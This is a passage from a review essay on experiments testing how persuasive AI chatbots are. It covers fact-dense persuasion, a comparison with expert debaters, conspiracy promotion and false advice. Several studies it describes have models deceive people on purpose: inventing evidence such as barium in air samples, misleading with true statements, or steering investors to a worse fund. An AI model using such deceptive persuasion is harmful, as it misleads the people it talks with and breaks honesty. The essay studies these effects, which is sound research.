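Personalization mattered much less. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial rating and written reasons, and in some conditions also facts such as age, education and party. They also trained models on such data. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added as much as one point. If AI persuaded people mainly by finding each person's particular weakness, knowing more about them should have helped more.

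The researchers also randomly assigned each conversation one of eight instructions. The basic instruction, simply to be as persuasive as possible, produced an effect of 8.3 points. An instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence produced 10.6 points, 27 per cent more and the largest effect of the eight. Moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, did worse than the basic instruction. So did deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's views at length. Human campaigners use both methods, which may work better for them than for a chatbot.

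To see why the factual instruction worked, the team used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Professional fact-checkers did the same for a sample, and their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87. Instructions that led models to make more claims also made them more persuasive, by about 0.30 points for each additional claim. Information density accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion across all experimental conditions, and for 75 per cent among models that their developers had post-trained.

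The evidence that claims caused the persuasion is indirect. The researchers randomized the instructions but not the number of claims, and telling a model to use facts also changes its tone and structure. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion is also uncertain because there were only eight instructions. The estimate is 0.77, but the data are compatible with values from 0.09 to 0.99.

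Conversations were more persuasive than static messages, as the vigilance account predicts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, by 41 per cent for GPT-4o and 52 per cent for GPT-4.5. But the conversations also gave people more to read. In the second experiment by Costello and colleagues, one message that addressed the participant's own reasons achieved an estimated 79 per cent of the effect of a full conversation. Most of a conversation's effect may therefore come from answering people's stated reasons once.

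### Less accurate as well as more persuasive

The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 per cent of all the claims as more accurate than not. For claims made by the more persuasive of the two GPT-4o versions, the share was 62 per cent under the instruction to use facts and 78 per cent under the other instructions. Choosing the replies with the highest predicted persuasiveness also lowered the accuracy of the open models by about 2 percentage points.

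The most persuasive combinations of model, instruction and training had an effect of 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. In these conversations the AI made 22.5 claims on average, and 30 per cent of them were inaccurate.

The falsehoods may have been a by-product of making so many claims, since a model may run out of well-supported facts. Across the conditions, inaccurate claims did not add to persuasion once the researchers took the total number of claims into account. They also told one model to invent information, and it became no more persuasive, but this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points over the ordinary factual instruction. More importantly, inaccurate claims may still persuade people as well as accurate ones do, and a vigilant listener ought to give them less weight.

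### AI against practised persuaders

If the number of claims matters, AI should have an advantage over even very good human persuaders because it can write faster. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated one of ten British policy proposals, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI models were instructed to provide information, which had worked best in the earlier experiments.

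| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Came top in a four-round persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the issues and did about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, coached | About 8 more hours practising with the AI and reviewing their conversations | 9.7 | 4.1 |
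| 19 professional canvassers | Received the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions, and the best persuaders in most groups could win £1,000. In coaching, the debaters could see how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written at any point. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but their gain of 1.0 point could be due to chance. The AI's lead of 4.1 points over the coached debaters comes from a comparison within one experiment, whereas the other leads in the table pool several. The AI's lead before coaching, calculated in the same way as the 4.1, was 6.0 points.

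### Slowing the AI down

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a constrained AI. They kept its messages to about the debaters' length and delayed each one for as long as a debater would have needed to write it. Its replies averaged 55 words and took 92 seconds.

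Once constrained, the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters. The estimated difference between them was 0.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The constrained AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unconstrained one. The number of turns per conversation does not explain this gap, since it was almost the same for both (6.4 and 6.5).

Constraining the AI lowered people's ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned by almost 12 points each on a 100-point scale. Ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by 6 or 7 points, and it seemed more human than the unconstrained AI. The constraint therefore affected the perceived content of the conversation more than its warmth. However, people gave these ratings after the conversation, when they had already changed their minds, which may have influenced their answers.

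The constraint also reduced the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasion. The relationship is logarithmic, so an increase from 4 claims to 12 is associated with about the same gain in persuasion as an increase from 12 to 36. When the researchers compared conversations with the same number of claims, the AI no longer had a reliable advantage over people. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

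The coached debaters' tie with the constrained AI fits this account less well. Coaching raised the debaters' output by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54 per cent, which implies that they made between four and five. The constrained AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive. If only the number of claims mattered, the AI should have been more persuasive. Either the debaters chose better claims, or they did something else that the count leaves out.

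The conspiracy experiments pose another difficulty for the idea that quantity is what persuades. In one condition, Costello and colleagues told the AI to keep its replies as short as possible while still being persuasive. It wrote half as many words and made a third fewer claims (17.7 per conversation instead of 26.2), yet belief fell by 13.8 points, compared with 10.9 under the ordinary instructions. If each claim added 0.30 points to the effect, as in the 2025 political experiments, making 8.5 fewer claims should have reduced it by about 2.6 points. The data for the short version are hard to reconcile with a reduction of more than 1.5 points. A claim about a conspiracy theory may not have the same effect as a claim about a policy proposal. But the model cut mainly social and rhetorical material and kept its evidence, which suggests that a few well-chosen facts can be as persuasive as many.

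### Persuading people to give money

The last of the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues measured what people did rather than what they said they believed. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked with a canvasser or with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a control group that had an unrelated conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more.

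The researchers told the AI to provide concrete facts about what a donation achieves, because earlier research had found that conversations dense with facts are very effective at changing attitudes but less effective at getting people to take political action. The kind of fact may matter more than the number of facts when the aim is action.

The experiment didn't include an AI limited in how much it could write, so it can't show how much of the difference came from the amount the AI wrote. Participants also rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven methods of encouraging donations that the researchers asked about, including arousing emotion and prompting people to imagine regretting a refusal. Higher ratings on every method may reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. The donations do show that the AI's influence went beyond polite answers on a rating scale, at least when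 acting on it cost no more than a pound.

### The vigilance reading

People who weigh evidence should change their minds more when they receive more of it, if it is relevant and new to them. On this reading, AI is more persuasive than a human debater because it can draw on more information and find the fact that answers a particular doubt. Hackenburg and colleagues connect their results to research on human campaigns, which finds that messages with more information are more persuasive and that people change their minds most about candidates they know little about.

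The effect of prior knowledge partly fits this. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue (the 25th percentile) and 5.4 points among those who knew more (the 75th percentile). Well-informed people may have already heard more of the AI's facts, or they may have recognised more of its errors. The comparison doesn't separate true claims from false ones, so it can't show which explanation is right. The pattern did not appear in the conspiracy experiments, where people who said they had heard many counterarguments before changed their minds about as much as those who said they had heard few. Those who had heard many may still not have heard the ones the AI used.

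Costello and colleagues found another sign of careful thinking in data from one of their earlier experiments. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about willingness to revise beliefs in the light of evidence moved 3.7 points further for each standard deviation in their score. They filled in the questionnaire about 12 days after the conversation, so changing their minds might have led some of them to describe themselves as more open-minded. That does not seem to have happened, since people who had discussed an unrelated topic scored about the same.

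People also take a persuader's purpose into account. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) found that a fact-heavy chatbot shifted attitudes by 12.6 points, but by only 6.3 when people first saw its instructions to persuade them. If people responded only to the number of claims, seeing the instructions would have made no difference.

### The credulity reading

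A conversation with the unconstrained AI typically took about 14 minutes and contained 37 checkable claims, or one every 23 seconds. In that time people also had to read everything else and write their own replies. They could compare some claims with what they already knew, but had little time to think about any of them and hardly any to look them up. So they might have treated the number of claims as a sign that the case was strong.

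The accuracy data are the most direct support for this in these experiments. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with a feeling of having learned a lot, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that both kinds were about equally associated with persuasion. The total number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness between groups, and the number of accurate claims for 75 per cent. If people had filtered out the inaccurate claims, the number of accurate ones should have been the better predictor.

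People seem to have had almost no sensitivity, in the signal detection sense, to whether claims were accurate. They may still have checked the claims against what they knew, since an invented percentage about housing costs can fit everything a careful reader knows about housing.

The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, is consistent with both readings. According to the summary in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025), people who care about an issue take a "central route", examining the logic of the arguments and noticing the weak ones. People who are distracted or uninterested take a "peripheral route", on which a large number of arguments can make a case look credible even if they are superficial. Adding weak arguments should therefore help persuade an inattentive audience but do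 little to persuade an attentive one. None of these experiments tested that prediction, which would require deliberately adding weak arguments and comparing people who care about the issue with people who do not.

The model also predicts that opinions people form with little thought should fade sooner, which Hackenburg and colleagues could examine. If the AI's long, rapid messages had prevented people from thinking, its effect should have faded faster than that of human persuaders. When the researchers contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI had kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans had, so people apparently thought no less about its messages than about the humans' messages, although they may have thought fairly little about either.

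### Why a long list of facts may mislead a careful listener

Counting someone's facts is a reasonable way to judge their case, as long as the speaker is human. A person with a weak case usually runs short of specific facts, and a person who doesn't know the subject runs short sooner. Suppose the probability of producing a dozen relevant facts in a short conversation is 0.8 for someone with a good case and 0.2 for someone with a bad one. Hearing a dozen facts then has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of the case, even if the listener can't assess any of them.

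If an AI can produce a dozen facts with probability 0.95 for either side, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the length of the list is not evidence for either side. An AI that writes 294 words in under a second weakens one of the safeguards Little describes, that a good case makes some messages easier to send, because it can supply facts for either side with almost no effort. Listeners who still treat the number of facts as a sign of a good case would be showing miscalibrated vigilance. This would explain why people respond to reasons and rate fact-filled conversations as informative, yet fail to notice which facts are wrong. The experiments fit this explanation but do not test it, since nobody measured what people inferred from the number of claims.

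### What the constrained condition leaves open

Constraining the AI changed the length of its messages, the speed of its replies and the number of its claims at once. Any of these could have caused the 4.2-point drop. A long message may look more expert whatever it contains. An instant reply may seem competent, or may arrive before people have thought of an objection. The analysis of claims and words helps a little to separate these causes, but it compares conversations that also differed in other ways.

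To separate the effects of speed, length and number of claims, an experimenter could run the constrained and unconstrained AI again alongside three new versions. A slow AI would send messages of about 294 words after a delay of 92 seconds. A brief AI would send about 55 words at once. An AI with few claims would reply at once and at full length, but make only about 12 claims per conversation and use the rest of its words to explain them. If the number of claims causes the unconstrained AI's advantage, the slow AI should keep that advantage, while the AI with few claims should do no better than the constrained one. If length is enough, both should keep it. If speed matters, the brief AI should beat the constrained AI even when both make the same number of claims.

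This would still not show whether people respond to the content of the claims. A further group could talk with an AI that made 37 claims, only 12 of them relevant to the issue. The rest would be true and specific but irrelevant, such as the year in which Parliament first debated a tax. People who weigh evidence should change their views about as much as they would after hearing the 12 relevant claims alone, while people who judge by quantity should change theirs as much as they would after hearing 37 relevant ones. The experimenter would need to check in advance that readers with plenty of time can tell the relevant claims from the irrelevant ones.

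To test for miscalibrated vigilance, the experimenter could first show half the participants that the same AI can produce an equally long list of facts for the opposite position on an unrelated issue, which gives them no evidence about the issue they will discuss. If people treat a long list as a sign of a good case, extra claims should persuade them less after this demonstration. If they respond to the content of the claims, relevant claims should still persuade them more than padding. If the demonstration makes no difference, and padding persuades people as much as evidence even when they know how easily the AI can produce it, credulity would be the better explanation.

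## Whether people resist an AI that argues for something false

If people are vigilant, a chatbot should persuade them more when it argues for a true claim than for a false one (a truth advantage), because false claims usually have fewer good reasons behind them. But a false claim could be just as persuasive, or more so, because a speaker who is free to invent evidence can supply whatever support the claim lacks.

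### The same model on both sides

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of an AI arguing for and against conspiracy theories in three experiments with 2,724 Americans. Unlike *Just the Facts*, it did not recruit believers. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The analysis kept only people who began between 25 and 75. Participants then exchanged up to ten messages with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. Its instructions allowed it to lie and invent evidence.

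In Study 1, 1,092 participants talked with a version of GPT-4o that had its safeguards removed. Their confidence in a conspiracy theory fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it and rose by 13.7 when the model argued for it, a difference in size that could easily be due to chance. In Study 2, 814 people talked with the standard version of GPT-4o, which promoted conspiracy theories just as readily. The results were similar, with a fall of 12.9 points and a rise of 11.9.

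One participant in Study 1 was 49 per cent confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The model told this person about classified documents, and said independent laboratories had found barium, aluminium and strontium in air samples. By the end of the conversation, the participant was 99 per cent confident and wrote that people needed to stand up to those in power.

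The design avoids some problems that make true and false claims hard to compare. Both concerned the same kinds of theory, and everyone started near the middle of the scale, where beliefs have room to move either way. But the study had no control conversation, so politeness towards the model may have inflated both effects and made a real advantage for true claims look proportionally smaller.

The two groups changed by similar amounts on average, but large changes were more common among people who heard the case against their theory. In Study 1, 16 per cent of them moved 40 points or more, compared with 8 per cent of those who heard the case for it. Small changes were more common in the direction of belief. Costello and colleagues suggest that the model convinced many people that a theory might have some merit, and convinced a smaller number to abandon one almost completely. Perhaps one decisive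 fact can disprove a theory, while suggestive details only add to a suspicion. This pattern is the only sign of a truth advantage in the first two experiments, and it needs confirmation because the researchers looked for it after they had the data.

However, people had a higher opinion of the model that promoted the conspiracy theory, which had permission to deceive them. Those who talked to it rated its arguments at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the model that argued against the theory. They also reported learning more new information and found the model more collaborative, and they thought it no more biased. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale when the model had promoted the theory and by 0.37 when it had argued against it. Participants had chosen theories they found partly believable, so arguing against a theory also meant questioning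 their judgment, which may explain the difference.

### An instruction to be accurate

In Study 3, with 818 participants, the researchers told the standard model to persuade people using only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing against the theories lowered confidence in them by 11.2 points, about as much as before. Arguing for them raised confidence by only 4.8 points, compared with 11.9 in Study 2.

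A second AI system with access to web search scored the accuracy of the model's claims from 0 to 100. In Study 2, claims in favour of conspiracy theories had averaged 77 and claims against them 89. With the new instruction, the averages were 90 and 91, so the model could apparently identify its doubtful claims.

It would be natural to conclude that people resist conspiracy theories once a persuader has to stick to the facts. But the instruction also changed what the model did. In about 15 per cent of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote the theory, it failed to do so. Often it began in favour and then, as it set out the facts, ended up arguing against. Those conversations lowered confidence by 14.4 points. If they are left out, the average for the rest comes to a rise of about 8 points. Nearly half of the drop from 11.9 to 4.8 therefore came from the model changing sides,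 and only the remainder from people finding its case less convincing. (The paper puts the reduction in the remaining conversations at 67 per cent, but its other figures imply that about 67 per cent of the effect *survived*.)

Some truth advantage remains after this correction. Costello and colleagues compared conversations about theories that the model would argue either for or against, and found that the case against a theory moved people 3.2 points further than the case for it. Participants also gave somewhat less weight to a case with its false claims removed, which is hard to explain if they accept any fluent text. The advantage is small, and the estimate is compatible with anything from 0.2 to 6.1 points.

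The other 8 points count against the idea that honest facts lead people to the truth. Psychologists use the word *paltering* for misleading someone with true statements. For example, a model could correctly say that a witness died before he could testify, but leave out that he was 90. Even in the first two experiments, most of the claims that promoted conspiracy theories were accurate. In the quarter of conversations whose claims were most accurate, confidence still rose by 13.4 points in Study 1, 9.7 in Study 2 and 8.2 in Study 3. Someone who looked up every sentence in these conversations would find few errors. To resist, they would have to work out what the model had left out, which is hard for someone who is unsure about the subject.

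### Questions with a right answer

Few people can check a claim about barium in the air while chatting. They are better placed to be vigilant when answering quiz questions, because they have some relevant knowledge and the experimenter can pay them for correct answers.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (earlier titled *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*), recruited 888 people to take a quiz and 354 to act as persuaders. The quiz had ten questions with two possible answers each, and quiz takers earned money for accuracy. Some worked alone, while others chatted during each question with a human persuader or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without knowing which. For each question, a random draw decided whether the persuader should argue for the right or wrong answer,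 and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. Quiz takers knew that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful", and they were not allowed to search the web.

People who worked alone chose the right answer 70.2 per cent of the time. When Claude argued for the right answer, people chose it 82.4 per cent of the time, a gain of 12.2 points. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, people chose that about 45 per cent of the time, and accuracy fell by 15.1 points. The gap between 82.4 and 45 per cent is therefore not evidence that Claude was more persuasive when it argued for the truth. Human persuaders raised or lowered accuracy by 7.8 points, depending on which answer they argued for.

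A second experiment used DeepSeek v3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as the persuader and replaced the forecasting questions with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. DeepSeek raised accuracy by 8.3 points when it argued for correct answers and lowered it by 17.5 points when it argued for incorrect ones. Accuracy had less room to rise than to fall, since three quarters of the answers were right to begin with.

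Quiz takers still had to rely on memory. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, set a problem that people could solve with the information in front of them. Participants decided how much of a regular income of 100 units to put into an index fund, and then chose between two providers of the same fund. Provider A took 2 units from each payment and 9 per cent of the final value. Provider B took 6 units and 3 per cent. For someone investing 100 units at a time, the comparison is:

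Provider A: (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.2

Provider B: (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.2

A chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini advised 600 investors and promoted a provider chosen at random. Provider B is better for some investors, but Provider A is better for someone investing 45 units, by 39.1 to 37.8. Market growth multiplies both providers' figures by the same amount, so it doesn't change which one is better.

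Without advice, 63.7 per cent of investors chose the better provider. That share rose to 87.2 per cent when the chatbot promoted the better one and fell to 34.4 per cent when it promoted the worse one. Human advisers who had no professional training and earned a commission had smaller effects in both directions. The chatbot was just as persuasive when it came from the investor's "bank" and investors knew that the bank's bonus depended on their choice.

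The signal detection measure d′ can be used to compare results across these tasks. Someone who ignores the persuader and relies on their own knowledge will agree with right answers more often than wrong ones, so d′ is above zero even without advice. Advice should raise d′ if people find the arguments for right answers more convincing than those for wrong ones, and lower it if some people follow the persuader blindly. The values below come from the percentages in the two papers and are approximate because they treat each group as one person.

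| Task and persuader | Right choices alone (%) | Persuader argued for the right choice (%) | Persuader argued for the wrong choice (%) | d′ alone | d′ with persuader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2 | 82.4 | 55.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Quiz, paid humans | 70.2 | 78.0 | 62.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Second quiz, DeepSeek v3 | 75.3 | 83.6 | 57.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Fund choice, GPT-5 mini | 63.7 | 87.2 | 34.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
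| Fund choice, paid humans | 63.7 | 80.1 | 48.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

d′ hardly changed, except for a small drop with DeepSeek. People did not follow the advice blindly, because what they already knew protected them about as much as before. But the arguments did not help them tell good advice from bad. People shifted from their own opinion toward the advice by about the same amount whether it was good or bad. Plausibility checking therefore seems to have worked in these experiments, while evaluating the arguments contributed little.

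The fund experiment makes it harder to blame this on claims that nobody could check. Still, more than a third of the investors chose wrongly on their own, so many of them probably didn't see which calculation to make. They also had little reason to look for it, because an investor putting in 100 units would have lost only about 6 pence on average by choosing the worse provider. People may reasonably accept advice without checking it when so little money is at stake. The experiment shows that people often skip a quick check that is available to them, but it doesn't show whether they would do the same with their own savings.

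The quiz takers did show some vigilance towards the source. With each further question they became 1.6 percentage points less likely to follow Claude to a wrong answer, while their willingness to follow it to a right answer did not clearly decline. Liu and colleagues also looked at what happened after Claude argued for a wrong answer and the quiz taker remained at least 80 per cent confident in the right one. People then followed Claude's advice 60.5 per cent of the time, down from 72.6 per cent. For human persuaders there was almost no difference (59.1 against 60.0 per cent). If the drop had appeared only because people who resist once tend to be stubborn, it should have appeared with human persuaders too. It seems that people trusted Claude less after catching it in an error, which they could do only on questions where they already knew the answer.

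### Explanations that do not follow

People can notice that some arguments are bad without any outside knowledge, because the conclusion does not follow from the premises. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested whether people do notice. In their experiment, 589 Americans rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system gave its own verdict, which was sometimes wrong, and participants could revise their rating. One group saw only the verdicts, such as "This is true". Another also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, a predecessor of the models in the other experiments. The main results concern news headlines.

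A wrong verdict with no explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. The verdict alone therefore accounts for about 70 per cent of the total effect, whereas in the conspiracy experiments a model that gave no reasons had only about a third of its usual effect. The difference may come from the subject matter. People had thought about their conspiracy theories and could give reasons for them, but many would have had no opinion about an unfamiliar headline. The system also resembled a fact-checker, and it is sensible to defer to a fact-checker that is usually right.

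People who said they trusted the AI were swayed more than others by a verdict without an explanation. Trust did not predict how much adding an explanation increased the effect. This agrees with the view of Sperber and his co-authors that an argument can persuade people even if they don't trust the speaker. However, people rated their trust at the end of the experiment, so they may have based their ratings partly on how convincing the AI had been.

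Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This does not show that people find lies more convincing, because deceptive explanations can have more room to change ratings. If someone already rates a true headline at 4.5, an honest explanation can raise that rating by only 0.5 points, while a deceptive one can lower it by 3.5. The researchers did not preregister this comparison, and it does not correct for the difference in room.

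To study logic, the researchers broke each explanation into premises and a conclusion. They called it valid if the verdict had to be true whenever the explanation was true. For example, "The senator opposed the bill because he cares about farmers" would be invalid if someone who cares about farmers could still support the bill. When a deceptive explanation defended a false headline, people believed the headline 0.35 points less if the explanation was invalid. Explanations had increased belief by about that much, so an invalid one had about the same effect as no explanation. When a deceptive explanation attacked a true headline, invalid logic did not weaken it, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

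People therefore rejected bad logic in one of the two cases. With only 28 headlines, a few unusual examples could have produced either result. If the difference is real, people may demand more of an argument for believing something than of one for doubting it. Two further results count against simple forms of the vigilance account. People who did better on a test of whether they stop to question their first answer were not detectably better at resisting deceptive explanations. And those who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines more after reading a deceptive explanation. Danry and his co-authors suspect that these people were overconfident about what they knew.

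### Evidence that the speaker made up

The three checks in the vigilance account offer little protection against invented premises. An argument can be logically valid even if its premises are invented, and a speaker can invent premises that fit what the listener already believes. Checking the source helps only if the listener knows that the speaker is willing to invent things.

The laboratory report about barium shows how much depends on the listener's opinion of the speaker. Suppose an honest speaker would be able to cite such a report with probability 0.5 if the government was spraying chemicals, and with probability 0.1 if it was not. The report then has a likelihood ratio of 5. Now suppose the listener thinks there is a one in five chance that the speaker would make up a report regardless of the facts:

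(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.60 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 2.1

If there is a one in two chance that the report was invented, the ratio falls to 1.4. The report reads the same in all these cases, so the listener cannot work out the right response by studying it more closely. A careful reasoner who believed the chatbot was an honest assistant would have changed their view a lot.

By this standard, the participants in the conspiracy experiments were not especially easy to persuade. A rise of 13.7 points from a starting belief of 50 implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 for the entire conversation. Someone who thought the model equally likely to be honest or to be arguing a fixed side could justify a ratio of almost 2 from its assertion alone. Changes in belief varied widely, and some people hardly moved while the participant who worried about aircraft went from 49 to 99. But most people seem to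 have treated a stream of detailed claims as fairly weak evidence, which credulous listeners would probably not do.

The participants also all started out unsure, and plausibility checking is weakest in people with no settled view. Costello and his co-authors chose such people because believers and sceptics differ in many other ways. People who are confident of the truth may resist an argument for something false much better. Some of the theories may also have been partly true, since the researchers did not require participants to choose a false one.

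These points defend the listeners' reasoning, but people who reason well can still be misled. A specific laboratory report, like a long list of facts, is better evidence from a human than from a chatbot, because a person who invented one would risk embarrassment if anybody asked for details. People who give a chatbot's report the same weight will believe it too readily.

### After the correction

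After rating their belief, everyone who had heard the model promote a conspiracy theory read a notice that the model might have given them false information, and answered questions to show that they had understood it. They then talked with a second AI, which had the transcript of the first conversation and instructions to correct each false claim in detail.

In Study 1, confidence in the theory dropped by 17.7 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In Study 2, it dropped by 14.6 points, to 3.2 below the start. (These figures and the earlier ones come from different statistical models, so they do not add up exactly.) Costello and colleagues take this as encouraging, and it does show that people still responded to evidence after a model had misled them, at least within a few minutes of acquiring the false beliefs.

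The reversal is weaker evidence that people were vigilant. A credulous person who believes whoever spoke last would also have become more confident in the claim after the first AI and less confident after the second. Because the notice and the rebuttal came together, we can't tell whether people discounted a source they now knew was unreliable or gave in to a new set of confident claims.

In Study 1, people who heard only the case against their theory ended 12.1 points below their starting belief, about 6 points lower than those who heard the case for it first and the correction afterwards. The case for the theory may have kept some influence after the correction, as the false crime reports did with the students in Brussels who knew which voice to ignore. But the gap could also reflect the second AI's narrower task. It was told to correct false statements, whereas the other model argued against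 the theories from the start, and much of what people had heard in favour of the theory was true.

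## Whether people learn to distrust an AI that keeps being wrong

Someone who can't tell whether an argument is sound can still judge the speaker by how often they have been right before. In a study by Liu and colleagues, quiz takers seemed to do this with Claude, but only where they already knew the answer. People often consult a chatbot because they don't know the answer, so they may never learn how often it is right unless they get ground-truth feedback, which means that a source other than the chatbot tells them whether it was right.

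Psychologists study advice with a method called the judge-adviser system. A participant, the "judge", answers a question, hears an adviser's opinion and answers again. The change between the two answers shows how much weight the judge gave the advice. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that judges gave other people's opinions less weight than their own and quickly formed a view of each adviser. Advisers lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one. But the advisers in such studies usually give only a number or pick one of two options, and cannot argue their case.

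*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people talked with the same AI adviser five times in a row. The adviser could argue for its advice.

### Five conversations

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. One question was which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forward (the answer is forward). The questions were hard enough that 90 students who tried them beforehand got 47 per cent right, slightly worse than guessing.

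They then discussed five of the questions by text with "an advisor". In the first three experiments, this was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie. Participants read that the advisor might not always be correct, but not that it would argue for assigned answers. Conversations were short, averaging 1.2 minutes in Experiment 1.

The first four conversations established the adviser's track record. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer in all four, a mixed one in two and an unhelpful one in none. The participant had answered all four questions confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly. Every adviser agreed with the participant on two questions and disagreed on the other two. Participants in the feedback groups saw the correct answer after each conversation.

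In the fifth conversation the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer. Some people would switch anyway because their first answer was a guess. Jones and colleagues estimated their share with a formula:

chance of switching without persuasion = (1 − c) ÷ 2

Here c is the participant's initial confidence as a fraction, not the criterion from signal detection theory. The formula assumes that someone with no confidence switches by chance half the time and that someone who is certain never does. No control group answered the same question twice without advice, so this assumption was not tested. The baseline was about 40 per cent in Experiments 1 and 2, where the final question was one the participant was very unsure about. It was about 3 per cent in Experiment 3, where the final question was the one they had answered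 correctly with the most confidence.

### The effect of feedback

The table shows how often participants switched to the AI's answer on the final question.

| Experiment | Average initial confidence | Feedback | Helpful AI (%) | Mixed AI (%) | Unhelpful AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | 21 | Yes | 95 | 80 | 61 |
| 2 (128 students) | 23 | No | 90 | 88 | 89 |
| 3 (203 students who had conversations) | 95 | Yes | 67 | not tested | 21 |
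| 3 (same experiment) | 95 | No | 38 | not tested | 48 |

With feedback, people relied much less on the AI that had been wrong. Without it, they relied on the unhelpful AI about as much as on the helpful one, as the gap between 38 and 48 per cent could easily be due to chance. Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times, so their participants might have differed in some other way. Experiment 3 ruled this out by randomly assigning people to receive feedback or not.

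The 61 per cent figure is the hardest for the vigilance account to explain. These students had just seen the adviser get all four answers wrong. On a question with two options, an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because the person being advised can pick the other answer.

Whether it was unreasonable to follow this adviser depends on what the student believed beforehand. A confidence of 21 on this scale means she gives her own answer about a 60 per cent chance of being right. Suppose she began with no opinion of the adviser and now estimates that it is right one time in six. When it disagrees with her, the chance that she is right should rise to about 88 per cent. If she instead recognises the adviser as a chatbot and remembers 20 earlier answers from chatbots, 16 of them right, then adding this adviser's four wrong answers makes the record 16 out of 24.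 Its disagreement now lowers the chance that she is right to about 43 per cent, so she would have good reason to switch even before considering its arguments. Jones and colleagues did not ask the students about their past experience with chatbots, so the 61 per cent could reflect either credulity or a strong and fairly sensible expectation that chatbots are right.

Students' confidence made a large difference. When they were sure of a correct answer and had seen the AI fail four times, it persuaded only 21 per cent of them, not reliably more than the baseline.

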